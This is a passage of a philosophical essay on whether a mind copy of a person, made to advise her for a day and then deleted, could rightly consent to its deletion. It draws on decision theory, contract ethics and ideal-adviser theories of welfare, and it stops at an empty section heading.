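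This criticism is a convincing reason to think an economy has less need for devoted copies, but it doesn't show that ordinary copies would be willing to be deleted. A farmer who respects his neighbour's fences while starving after a failed harvest has not approved of starving. Hanson expects some selection for emulations that accept such terms peacefully, though much less than a superorganism would require.

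A commenter under Hanson's post argues that a superorganism needs a particular set of values, and that its members might differ about everything else. Members who all share the value that "the individual is paramount" gain very little by sharing it, and this point applies directly to Alice.

### Making a copy agree

If Alice's copy would refuse, she might have someone alter it. Shulman allows for this too. He suggests trying different educational techniques on thousands or millions of copies, using the copies that respond best as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Employers could use such methods to make copies more willing as well as more skilled.

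*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes several minds that want to die because of how their makers built them. In one case, Disposable Comrade, artificial soldiers serve beside human ones. They are as funny and as individual as the humans, and they talk eagerly about seeing their loved ones after the war. But if a truck has a 5% chance of killing a human in the platoon, they will throw themselves in front of it. They call this honour and duty, but their makers programmed it into them and they cannot change it.

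These soldiers outwardly resemble Shulman's. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended a similar idea, arguing that creating willing artificial servants would not be wrong if they enjoyed their work and still wanted to do it after careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. They think the soldiers' makers have given them too little self-respect, since the soldiers treat their own lives as worth far less than those of people who are no more important.

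A harder case to judge is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose very first thought is to plunge into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. It knows its makers gave it this wish and is delighted. Second Probe makes the same plunge for the same reasons, but it started as a robot child, went to school and slowly decided to become a solar scientist. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, because it had the chance to consider other ways of living. They propose that any artificial mind with a human-like capacity to reflect on its values should have time to explore and perhaps change them.

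An unaltered copy of Alice resembles both probes. Like Sun Probe, it comes into existence as an adult with its values complete. But those values took more than fifty years to develop, through a process that it remembers and that nobody arranged to make it useful. If it accepts deletion because Alice had long been the kind of person who would, its willingness has a history much like Second Probe's. If a technician instead installed the willingness on Friday night, the copy holds a different conclusion from the one it remembers reaching through decades of reflection.

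*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a much harsher version of this, in which a company makes an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Whenever she has an unwelcome thought, the company induces stress, anxiety or fear until she stops thinking it. By the end, she deeply holds the values the company wants, and they feel authentic to her. The company also deletes many copies of her during the process, and Bradley and Saad count each as a distinct person whom it has probably wronged.

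They also ask whether Emma would consent to the company's constant surveillance of her. Perhaps she would by then, but they think her consent would be morally objectionable if it ultimately depended on deception and brainwashing. Her consent to deletion would presumably be objectionable for the same reason. They suggest that the company's most promising defence is that it has treated the copies so badly that they are better off dead.

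The company also gives Emma an aversion to reflecting on her own values, as a safeguard. Alice couldn't use this safeguard, because she made her copy so that it would reflect on her values for a year.

Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive about design and don't think it is generally wrong to give an artificial mind specific motivations. They say people should create such minds so that they are likely to approve of having come into existence. But they warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard if someone has engineered it. They have the same worry about selection, because if employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one such individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, comparing a class of delightedly servile AI persons to a race of slaves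 under a master race.

### Could Alice approve of the change?

If Alice leaves the copy as it is, it may refuse to be deleted, but if she alters it until it agrees, she can no longer argue that it agrees because it has her values.

On the figures used earlier, an unaltered copy scores its deletion at −10. Lowering the weight it gives its own life from 4 to 1 raises the score to +5, and any weight below 2 makes the score positive. This changes the one value that decides the question, though Alice might call it a small adjustment because the copy still has her memories, her politics and her love of her mother. She could use the same method to make almost anyone agree with her about anything.

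A more careful technician might keep the copy's self-concern as strong as before but redirect it, so that the copy feels about Alice's life exactly as Alice does. The copy would then rank every outcome as Alice does, and she could fairly say that they want the same things. But they would no longer have the same utility function, because Alice, in the copy's position, would value her own life rather than the original's. Exact copying had preserved this concern for one's own life, and the alteration produces agreement by removing it.

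This copy's position would also be precarious. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who wants whatever his owner wants. If the owner died, the butler would have to reorganize all his desires, but the owner would not have to do the same if he lost the butler. If the original died on Saturday, the altered copy would likewise lose the life it cared about most and have little interest in its own.

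A better reply for Alice is that people sometimes wish they cared less about themselves. She may think her fear of death is a weakness and that she would be wiser without it. An altered copy would then have values she endorses, even if she doesn't quite have them yet, and its willingness to be deleted would express her ideal of how to live.

One test of Alice's sincerity is whether she would accept the same alteration herself. If she wants it only for the copy, her endorsement looks like an ordinary preference for a copy that causes no trouble, which her self-concern could easily produce. Suppose she does want it for herself. She has the alteration on Thursday, is happy with it, and has her mind copied on Friday. The copy is exact and willing, so she has escaped the dilemma by becoming the kind of person whose copy would agree. She should now be almost as ready to accept deletion herself.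 But on Wednesday, before the alteration, she wanted to live and could not have agreed to deletion on behalf of a copy.

She might instead leave the choice to the copy. It wakes up unaltered on Friday, with her fear of death and her wish to be rid of it, and can ask for the alteration. This seems much more respectful, but the copy will know that accepting the alteration leads to its deletion on Monday and that refusing might save it. If it scores deletion at −10, it has the same reason to refuse the alteration, unless losing its fear is worth more than 10 to it. If deletion is certain either way, it may well accept, as a dying patient accepts medication for anxiety. It would then be calm on Monday, but it would have agreed only to the alteration, not to being deleted.

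## Whether an agreement made before copying can bind the copy

Alice could remind the copy that it has already agreed. Suppose that on Friday evening she decided to accept deletion on Monday if she woke up inside the computer. The copy remembers deciding this. People often hold each other to agreements that one side no longer wants to keep, so Alice may not need the copy to want deletion on Monday. Its consent on Friday, when there was only one person to consent, may be enough.

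### A choice that looks different after copying

In a comment under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai imagines an egoist who is about to split into two copies. Afterwards, one of the two will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. If the egoist expects even odds of being either one, the possible policies are worth:

- the chooser takes: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
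- the chooser gives: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Before the copying, then, the egoist hopes that the chooser will give, as it would whenever its chance of being the chooser was below two in three. Afterwards the chooser knows which one it is. If it is still an egoist, it takes the single unit, even though its character hasn't changed and it has heard no new argument. Dai concludes that the egoist would want to become some other kind of agent before the copying.

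A trader could profit from this. Before the copying, the egoist would trade as much as half a unit for a device that forced the chooser to give. Afterward, the chooser would trade as much as a whole unit to have the device removed. The trader could collect nearly one and a half units and leave everything else as it was. Decision theorists usually regard someone who can lose resources this way as irrational. But if the chooser is a different person from the egoist, the trader has only sold a device to one person and its removal to another.

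### Three ways to be selfish

Dai describes three designs for a selfish agent:

1. The agent cares about its own perceptions. An example is AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that tries to maximize the reward it receives.
2. The agent cares about the state of the world, and its values include a fixed, detailed description of the individual it favours.
3. The agent cares about the state of the world, but its values change as it learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

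The third design fits Alice's case surprisingly well. On Friday evening, both future minds have the same past observations, so Alice cares about both. Once one sees the inside of a simulation and the other sees her own bedroom, each stops caring about the other.

Dai thinks agents of the first and third designs would not endorse themselves on reflection, because they refuse to pay in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, gives a version in which a very reliable predictor doesn't yet know whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. She commits to asking you for $1,000 if it is odd. If it is even, she will give you $1 million, provided she predicts you would have paid had it been odd. Before anyone knows the digit, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. Once the digit turns out to be odd, paying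 only loses $1,000. An agent that has stopped caring about the even case will refuse, although it would earlier have wanted to make itself pay.

An agent of the third design could avoid this by freezing its values before they narrowed, which would turn it into the second design. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time in this way, which it calls "tiling", and sketches results for several decision theories. Dai's egoist passes on its selfishness perfectly, but it would want to prevent this. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, similarly suspects that selfishness is unstable, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

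Dai thinks people could instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind their values to what they were before it. Someone who rewound to before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them or leave them alone.

Alice might use this to suggest that the copy go back to caring as it did on Friday, when it cared about both of the minds to come. She could point out that it began to favour itself only because of what it happened to see when it woke up. But a copy that cared about both minds would still have a reason to object to its own deletion.

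The same difficulty affects Shulman's argument that if A creates B and C and cares equally about them, A will probably do best if they care equally about one another. In Dai's example, equal concern would make the chooser give up one unit so that the other gains two, but it would not make B accept death for a small benefit to C. Shulman's argument also gives only A a reason to want B to care about C. If B wakes up caring only about itself, it may agree that A would have preferred a more generous B and still see no reason to become one.

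### What the plan is worth on Friday and on Monday

Suppose a person makes a copy, consults it for a day and then deletes it. The person values continued life at 100, a day as the copy at 1, and the advice the survivor receives at 10. Without copying, the person has 100. If it is enough for the person that one successor survives, copying is worth 100 + 10 = 110. If the person expects even odds of being either successor, copying is worth 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 1 = 55.5.

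The first sum assumes that a person loses nothing important as long as someone suitably continuous with them lives on. This is close to Parfit's view, or to the weak wish in Lewis's account of division. The second assumes that the person will be exactly one of the two and might be the unlucky one. Parfit would deny that there is any further fact about which one the person will be, though many people would still worry about it on Friday evening.

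A third person might be certain she will be the original, perhaps because she thinks she is her body. The plan is also worth 110 to her, but her agreement is much less impressive because she expects somebody else to die.

The table adds the option of keeping the copy. The assumptions are that keeping it causes no loss, that its continued life is also worth 100, and that only the original benefits from the advice.

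| What the person believes on Friday | No copying | Copy and delete | Copy and keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surviving successor is enough | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Even odds of being either | 100 | 55.5 | 105.5 |
| Certain to be the original | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Both successors' lives count in full | 100 | 111 | 211 |

It is easy to move from one row to another without noticing. In *What counts as death*, Holden Karnofsky writes that he would think of being vaporized and recreated elsewhere as teleporting, which suggests the first row. But he also writes that if there were many copies of him, he would care about them all as he normally cares about his future selves, which sounds more like the last row. Someone can be relaxed about being replaced and still be sorry to lose one of two successors.

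For someone who thinks they are equally likely to be the original or the copy, copying and deleting is better than doing nothing only if the advice is worth more than 99, almost as much as a life. If the advice is worth only 10, they should go ahead only if they think their chance of being the copy is below about 9%.

On Monday the copy has had its day and given its advice. It can now accept deletion and get nothing more, or refuse and get another 100. It may be glad of its day, but it can no longer choose never to have existed. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as requiring people to judge their options from the time of decision. For the copy that time is Monday, and refusing deletion will not take away the day it has already had.

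A copy that sincerely thought one survivor was enough would not see its own deletion as a loss, so it could accept deletion without an agreement. Alice needs an agreement only if the copy has come to want its own survival as well.

### Promises and contracts

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson suggests that copies can accept the "terms" of their lives before they are made, including the terms on which those lives will end. He adds that once a society enforces property rights between strangers, enforcing them between copies of the same person should take little extra effort. One argument for holding a copy to such an agreement is that a cautious person might make no copies at all if the terms didn't hold, so the copy has its day of life because someone trusted that they would. The copy also remembers accepting the terms, while few people remember accepting the laws of the country they were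 born in.

The person who accepted the agreement did so before the copy existed. If the copy is a different person, it is more like an heir than a signatory. A father's debts may reduce what his daughter inherits, but he cannot sign a contract that ends her life. Unlike an heir, the copy remembers signing, but memory alone can't bind it. If a surgeon gave a stranger Alice's memory of signing, nobody would think the stranger had promised anything.

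A promise that Alice made only to herself raises a further problem. Someone who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. The copy remembers both making and receiving this promise, so it seems to have as much right as the original to release itself. Alice would do better to make her promise to somebody else, such as the owner of the computer.

Armstrong, a philosopher who has worked on decisions involving identical copies, holds that people can commit themselves to future decisions, for example by putting money in escrow, announcing their plans in public, or being tied to a mast, as Ulysses was. Armstrong makes exceptions for a future copy that doesn't remember the commitment and for one that has different preferences. Selfish copies fall under the second exception even when they are identical. He compares them to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right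 or wrong" but live in different countries. Alice's copy remembers Friday perfectly, but under Armstrong's rule her commitment still doesn't bind it.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that earlier intentions have this authority even without copying. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that a person at each moment is a separate decision-maker who must coordinate with their later selves much as they would with other people. An earlier self who can bind a later one should do so when it helps. But forming an intention does not bind anyone, and in his view it doesn't oblige the later self to follow through, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. This view is hard to accept about one person over time, but much easier to accept about a copy, which many people would call a separate decision-maker anyway.

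DiGiovanni acknowledges that commitments often work in everyday life because they change what the later self wants. Someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret may be unwilling, as a matter of conscience, to tell it even if nobody would find out.

The copy might have such a conscience, but it would need a very strong one. Suppose the shame of breaking its promise halved the value of the rest of the copy's life. It would still be choosing between 50 and nothing. To accept deletion, it would have to care about keeping its word as an end in itself, and more than it cared about living. A few people are like this. In Roman legend, the general Regulus went back to Carthage to die because he had sworn to return.

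If Alice, like Regulus, would keep a promise even when it meant her death, her copy would too, as long as it regarded Friday's promise as its own. The copy would then be willing to be deleted because it shared one particular value with Alice, her respect for promises. A stranger who had made the same promise and respected promises as much would be just as reliable.

A contract can also be carried out by force. The owner of the computer could switch it off on Monday at nine, whatever the copy said. This would ensure the deletion, but it would not be evidence that the copy was willing.

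### Two copies that choose alike

Carlsmith's best-known example suggests that similarity might bind copies even if they break promises and don't care about each other. You are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. The authorities make an exact copy of you, move it far away, and give both of you exactly the same inputs. Each of you can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for yourself. Your winnings are:

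| | The other sends | The other takes |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theorists, who think people should choose the act with the best effects, recommend taking. Your choice has no effect on the other program, and whatever it does, you are $1,000 better off if you take. Carlsmith thinks this is a serious mistake because the two programs will do the same thing, so either both send or both take. If you write a message on your whiteboard, the same message will appear on the other one. He therefore thinks you should send the money, since the other program will then send too and you will end up with a million.

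Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, discusses a prisoner's dilemma between a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess if neither cares about the other, and he would rather explain cooperation by what people care about. If Twinky minded her clone's years in prison as much as her own, silence would never be worse for her and could be much better, and she would not need a new decision theory to see this.

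This dispute matters less for Alice than it might seem to. If Carlsmith is right, the copy should consider what the original will do if it accepts deletion, but she will go home whether it accepts or refuses. Its acceptance may show that she would also have accepted in its place, but she is not in its place, so it gains nothing from this. Only the copy gives anything up on Monday, whereas in the twin dilemma each program pays $1,000 and receives a million because the other has also paid.

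The copy has also spent a year thinking, so its choices may be less like the original's by then. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Carlsmith, argues that cooperation requires only that both parties share a decision algorithm, not a whole mind. If so, the year may not matter much. But even perfect similarity would not help, because the original has no sacrifice to make in return.

The case becomes symmetrical if Alice and her copy both run on the same computer, which has room for only one of them after Monday. Each can agree to a coin toss or try to seize the machine. If both agree, each has an even chance of surviving. If only one agrees, the one who seizes the machine survives for certain. If both try to seize it, they will probably wreck it, and each has only a 10% chance of surviving. If continued life is worth 100 to each of them, the expected value for each is 50 if both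 agree and 10 if both try to seize the machine. As in the twin dilemma, trying to seize it is better for each of them whatever the other does. But if they choose alike, they should agree to the toss.

If the copy loses the coin toss and can still try to seize the machine, it faces a decision that the winner doesn't, since the winner has no reason to give anything up. The reasoning that led both to agree to the toss gives the loser no reason to abide by the result. That reason would have to come from a promise, a sense of fairness, or someone ready to enforce the result.

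The copy's similarity to Alice might still get it something smaller. *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023) discusses whether the twin dilemma gives people an extra reason to keep promises. Suppose Alice has promised the copy that she will finish its history of the disease. Next winter, with the copy gone, she will find this tedious and nobody will complain if she stops. If the copy keeps a promise that has become inconvenient, this is some evidence that she will too. Seeing the history finished might be worth 15 to the copy, which is a real benefit but much less than the 100 it would give up.

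### Policies chosen in advance

The remaining argument is that the copy should follow whatever policy would have seemed best before it knew whether it was the original or the copy. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on one such theory, introduces the theory as a remedy for desires that conflict over time. For example, someone may be indifferent between $100 in a week and $200 in two weeks, but strongly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year passes, they will lose some of their patience. An updateless agent keeps following the policy that looked best earlier, even as its situation changes.

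The copy's position resembles the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory* to defend a related theory. A traveller is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take him to the city only if the driver expects to be paid there ($10,000 in Carlsmith's version). Once the traveller is safe, he has nothing to gain by paying, but if he is the sort of person who wouldn't pay, the driver leaves him to die.

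Carlsmith would be happy to pay. He points out that in the desert he would willingly strap a bomb to his arm, set to go off if he didn't pay, so it seems sensible to learn to keep such commitments without the bomb. Similarly, Alice knows her own mind well, and she might not have made the copy if she had expected it to refuse. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov writes that an agent's policy determines which instances of it exist as well as how they act. He takes this as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm that all the instances run, rather than as any one instance.

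But the hitchhiker gets a much better bargain. He pays $10,000 and keeps his life, while the copy would give up its life for a day it has already had. Also, neither Alice nor the copy needed rescuing, since Alice would have been safe on Friday night without the plan and the copy did not yet exist.

DiGiovanni thinks even the hitchhiker may refuse to pay. He imagines that the hitchhiker's mother, who values her son's life as much as he does, meets him in the city. The driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone, demands that she burn $5. Most people would see no reason for her to do it, even though she is delighted that her son was rescued. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker in the city stands in much the same relation to his earlier self in the desert. That seems too quick to me, because the hitchhiker at least received the rescue he was bargaining for. The comparison fits the copy better, since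 the copy is grateful for an arrangement that somebody else made.

Schwarz gives an example in which the policy also determines whether someone exists. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born. He values being alive, even miserably, so by this reasoning he should have children. Schwarz objects that people who follow the theory in this case have much worse lives than people who follow causal decision theory. In a blackmail case, the theory advises the victim not to pay, because people known to refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the victim is already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". The copy could likewise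 argue that it already exists, so never having been made is not an option.

Defenders of updateless reasoning can reply that this begs the question, since they deny that people should consider only the options still open to them. DiGiovanni says they beg the question too, because a policy that maximizes money from a standpoint of ignorance does so only for someone who is still ignorant. I don't think the copy needs this dispute to be settled. It can accept the updateless method and ask which policy Friday's Alice should have chosen.

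If Alice expected even odds of being either mind, copying and deleting was worth 55.5 to her, compared with 100 for doing nothing and 105.5 for making the copy and keeping it. The plan was bad even from her earlier standpoint, so an updateless copy would have no reason to honour it. If she thought one surviving successor was enough, the plan was worth 110, and an updateless copy would have a reason to accept deletion if keeping it running cost anything. But it would have this reason only because it still judged survival as Alice did on Friday, and a copy that sincerely judged it that way would probably have accepted deletion without being updateless.

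The method would change the copy's answer in only one case. On Friday, Alice thinks one survivor is enough, but on Monday the copy wants to live anyway. An updateless copy would ignore the new wish. Whether it could do so depends partly on temperament, and Alice has very little evidence about her own because no ordinary decision has ever required her to give up everything for a policy.

### Where selfish copies can agree

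Armstrong's own theory allows selfish copies to reach the same decision. In one version of his main example, a machine tosses a coin. It creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. It then offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Each person has to decide the highest price, x, they would pay for the coupon without knowing how the coin landed.

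People devoted to a common cause count the money twice after tails. Their expected gain is 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x, or 1 − 1.5x, so they should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. For selfish people, the highest price worth paying depends on whom they count as themselves. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that either could be the one who exists after heads.

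- A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, and ignores the case in which Snow White exists alone. Her expected gain is 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x), or 0.5 − 0.75x, so her limit is also two thirds of a pound.
- A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whichever of them exists after heads. Her expected gain is 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x), or 0.5 − x, so her limit is half a pound.

In either case, Beauty and Snow White will settle on the same price without caring about each other, because after tails, buying the coupon is equally good or bad for both. Armstrong doesn't assume that they would make sacrifices for each other, and says it isn't obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three.

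When people are not in matching positions, they may disagree about who should get most of the benefit, so their decision becomes a negotiation. Armstrong says that his theory then needs an agreed way to divide the gains, which it does not provide. *SUDT*, which sets out a simplified updateless theory, similarly acknowledges that such theories can handle only very symmetrical games. Alice's plan gives one mind the advice and a future, and the other a single day. It therefore falls outside the cases these theories can solve, although they were a promising place to look for a way to bind selfish copies to an agreement.

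Armstrong also imagines a magical brand that makes all its wearers cooperate with each other. He says that a common ancestor of two agents would want both of them to take the brand. Alice on Friday is such an ancestor, and would surely want both her successors to wear it. Her wish explains why she would try to bind them, but the copy would still have to decide whether to take the brand.

If Alice believes she has an even chance of waking up inside the computer, she has a strong selfish reason to promise instead to keep the copy running. On the earlier figures, copying with this promise is better for her than not copying, as long as keeping it costs the original less than 11. She would be wise to sign the contract and pay the computer's owner on Friday, because by Monday the original will know she is safe and may no longer want to spend the money.

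## Whether a copy with its own stake can still advise for the original

Alice made the copy for advice, and an adviser can be useful without sharing its client's interests. A surgeon who is about to lose his job can still tell a patient whether to have an operation. The copy might dread Monday and still tell Alice the truth about her research and her family. Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what a better-informed version of that person would want for them, and Alice's plan looks like an attempt to build that version of herself.

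### What Railton asks the adviser

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton notes that people often want things that are bad for them. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines giving him complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. The result is Lonnie-Plus, who can see that Lonnie needs clear fluids.

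Let A be the actual person and A+ the idealized version of that person. On Railton's account, A's objective interests are what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Something is good for A if it would satisfy one of these interests.

Railton does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because the answer might be no use to A. A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't want more, but A may badly need some. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 give a simpler example in a post on ideal advisers. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, although a fully informed version of them would have no reason to.

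To answer Railton's question, A+ therefore has to imagine being in A's place and choose for the person there, rather than for himself as he is. Even a selfish adviser could work out the answer, because within the supposition he is choosing for himself. In the utility function used earlier, he puts A in the second place instead of himself.

Alice's copy should be very good at working out what it would want in her place, since it remembers being there. But it can do this without wanting Alice to get those things, or wanting to tell her what they are. This problem doesn't arise for Lonnie-Plus, because he exists only as part of a definition, which specifies the question he answers. Alice can ask her copy the same question, but she can't make it true by definition that the copy will answer only that question.

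*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes how a self-regarding wish can spoil an honest adviser's answer. Suppose A's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was before. A+, the smarter version of A who advises him, has the same desire. A+ would see being in A's condition as an enormous loss of intelligence, so he would want to die, even though A himself has not lost anything.

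The post considers two repairs. One treats the desire as about A, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A. The other asks A+ to suppose that he is A and always has been, and to say what he would then want. A commenter doubted that A+ could suppose this while using knowledge that A lacks. The reply was that A+ can use a fact without supposing that he knows it. For example, he might notice that a subject is fascinating and conclude that, if he had never heard of it, he should take a course.

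The copy could make the same mistake. After a year of thinking far faster than Alice, it might imagine moving into her life and notice mainly how slow everything had become. She would do better to ask it to suppose that it is the Alice at home, who has lived through one weekend since Friday.

### Understanding Alice and caring about her

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) defines what is good for someone as what one should want for them insofar as one cares about them. This can differ from what the person values. A severely depressed man may think that his welfare doesn't matter. Someone who empathized with him, seeing everything as he sees it, would share his feeling of worthlessness, but someone who sympathized with him would think that his welfare was important.

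The copy starts with nearly perfect empathy for Alice, because on Friday everything looked to it exactly as it looked to her. But it may not sympathize with her, because her concern for herself becomes the copy's concern for itself. Whether the copy also cares about Alice depends on how she would feel about another person very much like her. If she is attached to her own life but cares little about other people, the copy advising her will understand her but care little about what happens to her.

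But Alice may not need much sympathy. She wanted to know which of two things she values more, and Darwall treats this as a different question from which of them would benefit her. He associates taking a person's values seriously with respect rather than care. A toddler's refusal to eat broccoli may matter to a parent only as a sign that eating it will upset the child, but a grown child's wishes matter in themselves. The copy could respect Alice in this way and report that she values research more, even if it thought she would be happier with her family. It would still need a reason to be honest that was strong enough to compete with its wish to live.

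### Advisers who have changed too much

In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that an ideal adviser would be in a poor position to speak for an ordinary person. Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize four objections from Sobel's 1994 paper. A person's idealized selves at different times may disagree. To compare many possible lives, an adviser may have to live through them all, forgetting each before it starts the next, and it may be unable to judge them fairly when all the memories return. The process might also drive it insane. Finally, an adviser that had known something close to perfection might decide that its ordinary self would be better off dead, much as a person might think death better than living with severe brain damage. But the adviser would be judging how far the ordinary life fell short of its own, and the ordinary life might still be a good one.

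Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament of simulated versions of the person, which vote and trade with each other. They think this avoids the first three objections but perhaps not the fourth. *Against utilitarianism*, a post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, dismisses the idea that the adviser would despise its ordinary self as obvious anthropomorphism. That reply is fair if the adviser is an abstract judge, which one can define as free of contempt. But Alice's adviser has a human mind, so it can feel contempt and envy.

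The copy seems more likely to feel envy. Sobel's adviser looks down on an ordinary life from a much better one, but the copy has spent a year in a computer and expects to die on Monday. Thirty years in a laboratory and thirty years near family may both look wonderful to the copy, so it might struggle to take the difference as seriously as Alice does. Or it might resent her for asking.

Norlin (1995) reviews Rosati's paper, which makes two main objections. The first is that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this feels to them, her adviser needs empathy, which the woman herself may lack. The adviser's wishes for her may then leave her unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary self would love it. Rosati's second objection is that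 an adviser able to appreciate every possible life from the inside would have no personality of its own, and so no standpoint from which to prefer one life to another.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that her objections apply to advisers who know everything, not to those who know only as much as the person can know. Alice's copy is the second kind. It has read for a year and remains recognizably Alice, so it should still have preferences between the two lives.

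The first objection could still apply in a milder form. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) discusses a critic who says a person can hear what an ideal observer would want and coherently answer "So what?" One defence is that the observer is only a metaphor for the person's own corrected desires. Noggle doesn't think this helps, because the theory still makes a person's good depend on the desires of imaginary people quite unlike her.

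Zhuang (2025) raises this worry in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* with the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. With full information, David might come to love music and want his actual self to go. But the actual David may not care for music, and Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that going would then be good for him. Similarly, if the copy comes to love the history of medicine during its year, it may urge Alice towards a subject that bores her.

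Rosati, Noggle and Zhuang all discuss an adviser whose tastes have diverged from those of the person it advises. The copy's wish to survive is a problem even if its tastes have not changed. If it is exactly as attached to life as Alice is, it has as strong a motive to slant its report as she would have in its place.

### An adviser who exists only in the imagination

In an essay about the limits of idealized selves, Joe Carlsmith imagines consulting a ghost of himself. The ghost can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and see how things would have gone if he had acted differently. It has unlimited time and patience but isn't much cleverer than he is, and he trusts it more because he can understand it. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He also stipulates that the ghost's activity "somehow" has no moral significance, so he doesn't need to ask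 what happens to it afterwards.

A person who runs a copy can't make that stipulation. Railton anticipated part of the difficulty in a note, where he says that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his desires about himself when he considers what he would want in A's place. Railton calls this a measurement problem, because giving someone the knowledge needed to identify their interests may disturb those interests, just as asking people about their preferences can change their answers.

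Railton can call it a measurement problem because he doesn't think the adviser's wants make anything good. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie as a result. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If a decay event has a one in five chance of happening, a fully informed physicist will estimate one in five, but the laws of physics make that estimate correct. The copy therefore reports what is good for the original rather than determining it, and its report can be wrong.

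If the copy's wants determined what was good for Alice, it would be hard to say what was wrong with a biased report. David Enoch makes a similar point about a watch in a passage quoted under *Against utilitarianism*. People have reason to keep the watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right.

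Alice only wants to find out what she values, so she can tolerate some mistakes. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say that methods for helping a machine learn a person's values also need only be reasonably accurate. But if a copy wants to live, that desire will bias its mistakes.

### Would reflection make the copy less selfish?

The bias would matter less if a year of thought made the copy care less about itself. In a discussion with Carlsmith, Wei Dai raised the related question of whether the ghost inherits Carlsmith's desire for status, and how this would affect its thinking.

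Carlsmith replied that the ghost starts out valuing status as much as he does, but it is outside society and can't get any in the usual way. It might hope to impress hypothetical peers or try to win status for the Joe it left behind. But he expects that looking at the whole world would make it less invested in what happens to Joe, who would come to seem like one creature among many. It could still take his desire for status into account when advising him.

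Dai didn't find this very motivating. He saw no reason to imagine his own idealized self developing that way, unless some normative fact required it. He remained unsure how idealization should treat the desire for status.

Dai's doubt applies at least as much to the desire to survive. Carlsmith's ghost has no body and all the time it wants, so detachment comes easily to it. If we picture a reflective mind as calm and impartial, we have already assumed that reflection weakens self-concern. Some people do report that it weakened theirs. Parfit wrote that his death seemed less bad to him after he accepted his view of identity. But Alice's copy will spend its year going over everything that has made her life worth living, with a date set for its deletion. It could easily finish the year wanting to live more than it did at the start.

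Carlsmith's ghost is also a problematic model for a selfless copy, because the ghost loses interest in the person it is advising. If Alice's copy developed in the same way, it might accept its own deletion more readily, but it might also stop giving Alice's happiness any special weight. It could tell her to spend every remaining year in the laboratory because thousands of patients matter more than one doctor's evenings with her family. That could be good moral advice, but the copy would be giving it on behalf of the patients as much as Alice.

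### How the copy's stake could bend its report

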